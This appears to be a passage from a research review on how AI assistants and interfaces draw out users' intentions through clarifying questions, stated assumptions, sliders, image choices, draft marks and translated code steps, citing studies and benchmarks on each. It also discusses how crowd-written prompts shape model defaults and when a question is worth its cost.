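An agent can avoid the wrong guesses in the first three rows of the toast table by asking, but the agents in *AM-Bench* seldom did. In three of the four harnesses, fewer than 11% of the runs with unclear instructions included a question, and in the fourth 26.6% did. Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that if every question had brought back the complete instructions, the success rate would have risen by about 15 points for unclear goals but only 3 for unclear constraints. The second gain is smaller because agents rarely asked when the constraints were unclear,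 since they can carry on without knowing the limits but not without knowing what to produce.

Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time. The assistant can write the toast and add that it assumed Taylor is the guest of honour. But a stated assumption doesn't repair the answer. In three of the four conditions in Wen and colleagues' study, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing. This may be because agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, so it probably doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The user still has to read the assumption and, if it is wrong, object and wait for another answer, which is a nuisance when the answer is a long report.

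Irreversible actions need a stricter check. She and colleagues built a system that checks, before an agent carries out each action, whether the tool fits the request, whether details such as the amount and the recipient come from the request or earlier steps, and whether the request is still ambiguous. If a check fails, the system can block the action and ask the user. Compared with a model that only judged whether an action was acceptable, the system cut the error rate on misaligned actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second benchmark, it also intervened in fewer of the tasks that were going well (13.0% versus 31.2%).

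A check like this also helps to separate a good inference from a guess. An agent that refuses to charge a customer twice can cite the payment log, while an agent that has made up its own rule has no such evidence. The assistant can draft the toast on a guess, but it should ask before emailing it to Taylor, as Terry and colleagues recommend for actions that can't be undone.

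## Interfaces that draw out more of the intention

An assistant that checks before it emails the toast to Taylor can prevent a bad result, but the user still has to describe the result they want. Some interfaces make this easier by letting the user move a slider, choose between pictures or correct a list of steps, all of which take less skill than writing a complete description.

### Adjusting a result

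Spellburst, the tool for which Angert and colleagues collected descriptions of the rings, lets artists switch between prompts, sliders and code. An artist starts with a sketch (a short program that draws a picture) and types a change. The tool draws the new version next to the old one and joins the two with a line, so an artist who dislikes the result can go back and branch off in another direction.

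In the researchers' example, an imaginary artist called Ash turns some concentric circles into a topographic map with peaks and valleys. The tool adds sliders for the size and number of the circles and the strength of the random variation, and links them to phrases in the prompt. Ash can then make the terrain more uneven without searching the code for the right number or finding words for how uneven it should be.

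The tool makes these links by having a language model pick out the key phrases in the prompt, match them to named variables, and then write the program using those variables. A property that the model did not make into a variable gets no slider.

The tool also suggests how to continue a prompt. When Ash starts to ask for more planets in another sketch, it suggests adding rings to some of them, which she hadn't thought of.

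Angert and colleagues based worked examples on selected crowd descriptions, pairing a request with suitable code in each. The tool sends examples along with the artist's request so that the model (GPT-3.5, now old) can imitate them without further training.

Eleven artists who make pictures with code tried Spellburst and did similar tasks with ChatGPT and their usual programming software. They made four small changes and four large ones, then worked freely for 15 minutes. They liked using prompts for large changes, where they often had no particular code in mind, and one was glad not to need to be so precise. They were divided about small changes. One artist with a clear idea found explaining it to the model more frustrating than writing the code, while another was happy to avoid writing loops.

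The size of A, the set of acceptable outputs, may explain the difference. An artist who asks for a mountain range will probably accept many mountain ranges, but one who wants a slightly thicker line will accept only a few thicknesses. The artist can specify a thickness more exactly with a slider than with words.

The trial can't show how much the sliders, the suggestions or the crowd's examples contributed. Most artists who preferred Spellburst to ChatGPT cited its layout and branching, and nobody measured whether the pictures came closer to what the artists wanted. One artist wanted to switch parts of the prompt on and off to see what each did, so the links between phrases and sliders had not made those effects clear enough for that artist.

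### Choosing between pictures

A slider helps once there is a picture to adjust, while the tool in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* starts by asking questions. If a user types "an app icon for hiking", it asks what the main element should be and shows icons with mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. The user clicks on one or types a different answer. When the user is ready, the tool writes the image prompt from the answers.

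It chooses each question in four steps:

1. A language model lists features that the user hasn't settled yet, such as the main element or the colours, with a few possible values for each.
2. The model imagines a number of complete pictures that fit the answers so far. The share of these pictures with each value serves as the probability that the user wants it.
3. The tool gives each possible question a score, which is higher if the answer is uncertain and if the feature has a large effect on how well the picture will match the intention.
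4. The tool asks the question with the highest score, records the answer and starts again.

The score is:

gain = w × H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here w is the feature's importance, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible answers. H is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

Suppose the model imagines 20 hiking icons. The numbers in this table are invented, and the logarithms are to base 2.

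| Question | Imagined icons | H | w | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main element? | 8 mountains, 6 boots, 4 backpacks, 2 trails | 1.85 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| Background colour? | 5 blue, 5 green, 5 white, 5 orange | 2.00 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Drawing or photograph? | 19 drawings, 1 photograph | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.23 |

The tool asks about the main element. The background colour is more uncertain but matters less.

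The third question shows a weakness of the method. The probabilities are the model's predictions about users in general, so somebody who wants a photograph will probably have to say so unprompted. If all 20 icons were drawings, the tool would gain nothing by asking. Richter and Papadakis found the same problem when all the programs were based on the same wrong reading.

When the tool illustrates the possible answers to a question, it changes only the feature the question is about and keeps the image model's random starting point and settings the same. Otherwise, a user might choose an answer such as boots because its picture happened to have a nicer sky.

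In the main test, 128 people recruited on Prolific each received a type of design task, such as a logo or a dream interior, and decided for themselves what they wanted. For up to 15 minutes, half used the tool and half wrote and edited their own prompts. They then rated how well the system had helped them get what they had in mind, with questions based on the three gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues described. The average total was 21.84 out of 28 with the tool, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 without it.

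People who used the tool also needed fewer attempts to get a satisfactory image, 4.88 on average compared with 8.06. But the 64 of them answered 676 questions, an average of ten or eleven each, to save about three attempts. They didn't report a significantly higher workload, perhaps because clicking on a picture is easy. On average they rated 53% of the questions as useful, and a few wished they could skip questions or go back.

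These ratings are weaker evidence than a comparison with a known target. Someone who chooses mountains and gets them may feel that the tool understood what they wanted, even if they would have preferred a campfire, an option it never showed.

The researchers ran a test with known targets, in which language models played the users. For professional design tasks, the average similarity to the target on one measure was 0.471 with the original prompts and 0.513 when a model rewrote them without asking anything. It was 0.596 when a model chose questions without the formula and 0.613 with it. Most of the gain therefore came from asking questions, although using the formula gave good results with fewer of them.

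### Three questions before a letter

Written questions suit requests that pictures can't illustrate. Tix (2024) tested a website that asks the user three questions before it writes a letter, memo or short report (*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*). A language model lists ambiguities, points that deserve more thought, and tips the user may not have considered, then turns the three most important into questions. The website writes one document using the answers and another from the original request alone, and shows them side by side in random order.

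The study covers 71 requests from 65 people, ranging from an email to a friend after 20 years of silence to a divorce letter for a cat. People preferred the document based on their answers in 41 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in five. Tix reports the difference as significant, but a two-sided test on these counts gives a borderline p-value of about 0.07.

The answers may not account for the whole difference either. The model's instructions included a request for "creative original insights" only when it wrote from the answers, and that request alone could have made the document better. In the 36 cases where people asked for changes to at least one document, the preference afterwards was 18 to 13, which was no longer significant. Correcting a draft may have some of the same benefit as answering questions beforehand, but 36 cases are too few to be sure.

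The study is more informative about which questions people value. In a pilot, people saw little point in being asked for simple details, such as the name of their organisation, that they could add when they edited the letter. They preferred questions that made them think, and 74% agreed that answering had made them consider their request in new ways. 59% disagreed that answering was annoying.

Tix's system always asked, unlike Pickering and colleagues' receivers, who seldom used their chance to.

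Even a system that always asks questions has to know which ones are worth asking. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, learn this from tasks with known answers. One model receives a vague request, the correct answer and a draft checklist of what a prompt should specify, and writes a fuller prompt. A second model tries to solve the task from that prompt alone. The method then revises the checklist to increase the number of correct solutions, and rejects prompts that copy too much of the answer.

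One checklist for short programs includes whether to count digits or whole numbers, the ambiguity that confused the receiver who asked about 1223. Users can read the checklist before they write, or developers can put it in a model's instructions so that the model asks about missing items. The second use raised the success rate on a set of incomplete programming tasks by about 33 percentage points after ten turns. However, the method develops its checklists with a simulated user, a model that has access to the correct answer, and real users won't always know how to fill in each item.

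### Reacting to a draft

Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied what people want but don't request. They showed ten people small AI-generated apps, such as an event planner with a budget and a timeline, and asked what they would keep or change. The participants named 332 changes. The largest group, 123, concerned how part of the app behaved, such as letting users enter their own numbers and see the result.

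No single default could have satisfied the three participants who objected to the same pie chart of the budget. One wanted to open each slice and see a smaller pie chart inside. Another wanted a plain list, because what to buy mattered more than percentages. The third had no use for the proportions.

Some participants did not request such changes because they thought the app looked finished. One said that he was used to seeing shadows and rounded corners in a finished product, and that he would have known from plain boxes that he could still change something. Others found it hard to imagine a different design after seeing the first. Some also feared that a request about one part would change everything else.

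The count of 332 probably overstates how much people had been missing, because the researchers asked them to look for changes. But it shows that an unedited result is little evidence of whether the user is satisfied.

Kim and colleagues then built a tool that generates an app, looks for decisions the request didn't settle, and marks some of them. For example, it may tint a weekly budget it has assumed, so that the user can type in the real one. It can also offer alternative layouts, leave a slot empty, or show a rough sketch before it builds the finished version.

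Twelve people each used the tool for three tasks. They saw 330 marks and acted on 139. They rated 169 of the preferences involved and said that 63% had occurred to them only when they saw the mark. Participants acted on half of the more prominent marks and 37% of the less prominent ones. They responded to 24% of marks the first time the marks appeared, but to only 13–15% of those that reappeared after being ignored.

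Participants welcomed the marks they ignored almost as much as the ones they used, with average ratings of 3.97 and 3.98 out of 5. Sometimes the alternatives had confirmed that the original was fine. Counting only clicks would therefore underestimate how useful the marks were. Still, the study didn't test an app without marks for comparison, or measure whether the finished apps worked better.

### Checking the system's reading

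An interface can also show users how it interpreted their words. In *"What It Wants Me To Say"* (2023), Michael Liu, Advait Sarkar and colleagues describe a tool for analysing spreadsheets. The user types a request, and Codex, an early OpenAI model, writes Python code for it. The tool runs the code, shows the result, and translates the code back into steps in plain language that the user can edit and run again.

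Suppose a manager asks for "sales by region", and the tool shows a result with these steps:

1. Group the rows by "region".
2. Calculate the average of "sales" for each group.

A manager who wanted totals can see the mistake without reading any Python, and can change "average" to "sum".

The steps also show the user what level of detail works. "Analyse my sales" is too vague, while an instruction to go through the rows one at a time gives more detail than the system needs. Each step falls between the two, with a column name and one operation. Users can imitate this in their next request, as Brennan's students picked up a database's words from its answers. Such copying helps people learn here, although it spoils the data in an elicitation study.

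The researchers had 24 people use either this tool or a version whose help was based on general principles for phrasing requests. Those who saw their own code translated into steps better understood what the system could do and what kind of wording it needed. The study was small, and Codex is long out of date. Current models accept much looser wording, so people have less need to learn how to phrase requests, but they still need to check how the system interpreted them because a phrase like "sales by region" is still ambiguous.

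A list of steps shows only what the code does. If the "sales" column includes orders that customers later returned, step 2 will look correct even though the totals are too high.

### Defaults learned from crowd-written prompts

Models fill many gaps in a request without asking, and they learned to do this partly from prompts that paid workers wrote. An early and influential example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote prompts, and wrote good answers to their own and customers' prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, it trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly.

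The contractors had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and they skipped very unclear prompts. Suppose someone asks for a thank-you note to a colleague without specifying length or tone. The contractor has to choose, and might write four friendly sentences. After training on thousands of choices like this, the model has learned that a short, friendly note is a likely answer when the prompt doesn't specify otherwise.

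The rankings can narrow the range further. If 70% of contractors prefer the short note and 30% a longer one, the second model will give the short note a higher score. Training for high scores can then make nearly every note short, so people who want a long one have to ask for it. Such splits were probably common, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

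Other projects have since collected training prompts in different ways. In 2023, employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers, and more than 13,000 volunteers contributed to the OpenAssistant collection. *Self-Instruct* (2022) started from 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more. Generated prompts take little human effort, but they may not leave out the same things that people do. *WildChat* (2024) released a million real conversations with ChatGPT, which show what people actually typed but don't record what they intended.

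In elicitation studies, researchers know the target each writer is describing, so a developer could reward a model for producing what the writer meant from these descriptions. The model might then learn which details people usually forget to mention, at least for the kinds of target that researchers choose.

Preferences differ from person to person, so even the best possible prediction can't fully resolve an underspecified prompt, as Tix (2024) argues in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*. Some newer training methods therefore teach models to interact better with the user. *CollabLLM*, for example, rewards a model for its effect on a conversation over several turns. If raters judge each reply separately, a question may look worse than a guess because it gives the user nothing yet, even if it leads to a better answer two turns later.

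### When a question is worth the trouble

A question costs the user some time, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely enough to prevent a costly mistake:

chance that the answer changes the result × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

If there is a 10% chance that the assistant has misunderstood who is giving Taylor's toast, and a new draft would take the user five minutes, asking saves an average of 30 seconds, so a ten-second question is worthwhile. Asking whether the toast should have a title probably isn't, because the user can delete a title in two seconds.

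*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that makes an agent weigh asking another question against risking a wrong proposal. Its simulated users want something specific, such as black jeans in a certain size for under $20, but their first message omits or misstates part of it. The standard user starts with ten points of patience and loses two for each question and four for each wrong proposal.

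When the task was to change retail orders, an agent with a simple method of asking questions succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for an agent that couldn't ask. Asking helped much less in online shopping, where the agent that asked averaged 54.8 out of 100 and the one that couldn't averaged 52.5. One published method for choosing questions scored only 45.6 there, worse than not asking. Only 29% of its questions were about something the user wanted but hadn't yet revealed, though the simple method's share wasn't much higher, at 36%.

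These results show that questions about the wrong things can leave an agent worse off. One of Kim and colleagues' participants asked for "better questions, not more questions". The results from simulated users don't show how many questions an interface should ask, because real users may put up with more or fewer.

### When a question changes the preference

Questions can also lead people to reconsider what they want. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a question about a relevant topic can make the simulated user silently change a requirement. But the researchers set the probability of a change themselves, at 20% for a "rational" user and 80% for a "dependent" one, so the benchmark can't show whether questions change real people's minds. It also can't show whether questions make changes more frequent, because a change prompted by a question replaces one that might have happened later.

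The benchmark shows how much it can matter when an agent misses a change in what the user wants. In the retail tasks, the simple asking method succeeded 86.9% of the time when users' wishes stayed the same and 67.6% of the time when they could change. Even an agent that asked the right question may act on an outdated answer.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions with a company's working agent and found that real users revise their requests. They don't report whether questions prompted these revisions, so the evidence that questions cause people to reconsider comes from the smaller studies of real users. Tix's participants mostly agreed that they had seen their request in new ways, and Kim and colleagues' participants said that 63% of the preferences they rated came from the marks. One person who used the hiking-icon tool for a different task said a question about lighting "made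 me realize I cared about that".

This evidence is all self-reported, but it makes it very likely that questions lead some people to reconsider. We can't tell from it whether a question revealed a preference the person would have had anyway or created one. The options offered clearly matter. When Kim and colleagues' participants expressed a preference at a mark, they picked one of the tool's alternatives 79% of the time. In the study of image prompts, only 4.6% of answers used the "Other" option, either because the suggestions fitted well or because clicking was easier than typing.

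A preference that lasts is more likely to be the person's own. Kim and colleagues found no sign that participants chose the same design when a similar decision came up again, but they had only six comparable pairs. A better test would ask a random half of participants about the lighting in their picture, then show everyone the same scene in several kinds of light a week later, without labels. If the people who were asked still chose the light they had requested, their preference would have lasted. The other half's choices would show how popular each kind of light was among people who had not been asked.

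A preference that a question creates is harmless if the user ends up with a picture they like. It becomes a problem when the system treats a casual choice as a firm requirement, or when its suggestions keep the user from thinking of something better. An interface can reduce both risks by offering "no preference" as an answer and letting users revise earlier answers. It could also ask for the user's own idea before showing any options. The model's slow response had a similar effect for one of the Spellburst artists, who could start a second idea before the first picture appeared and influenced it.
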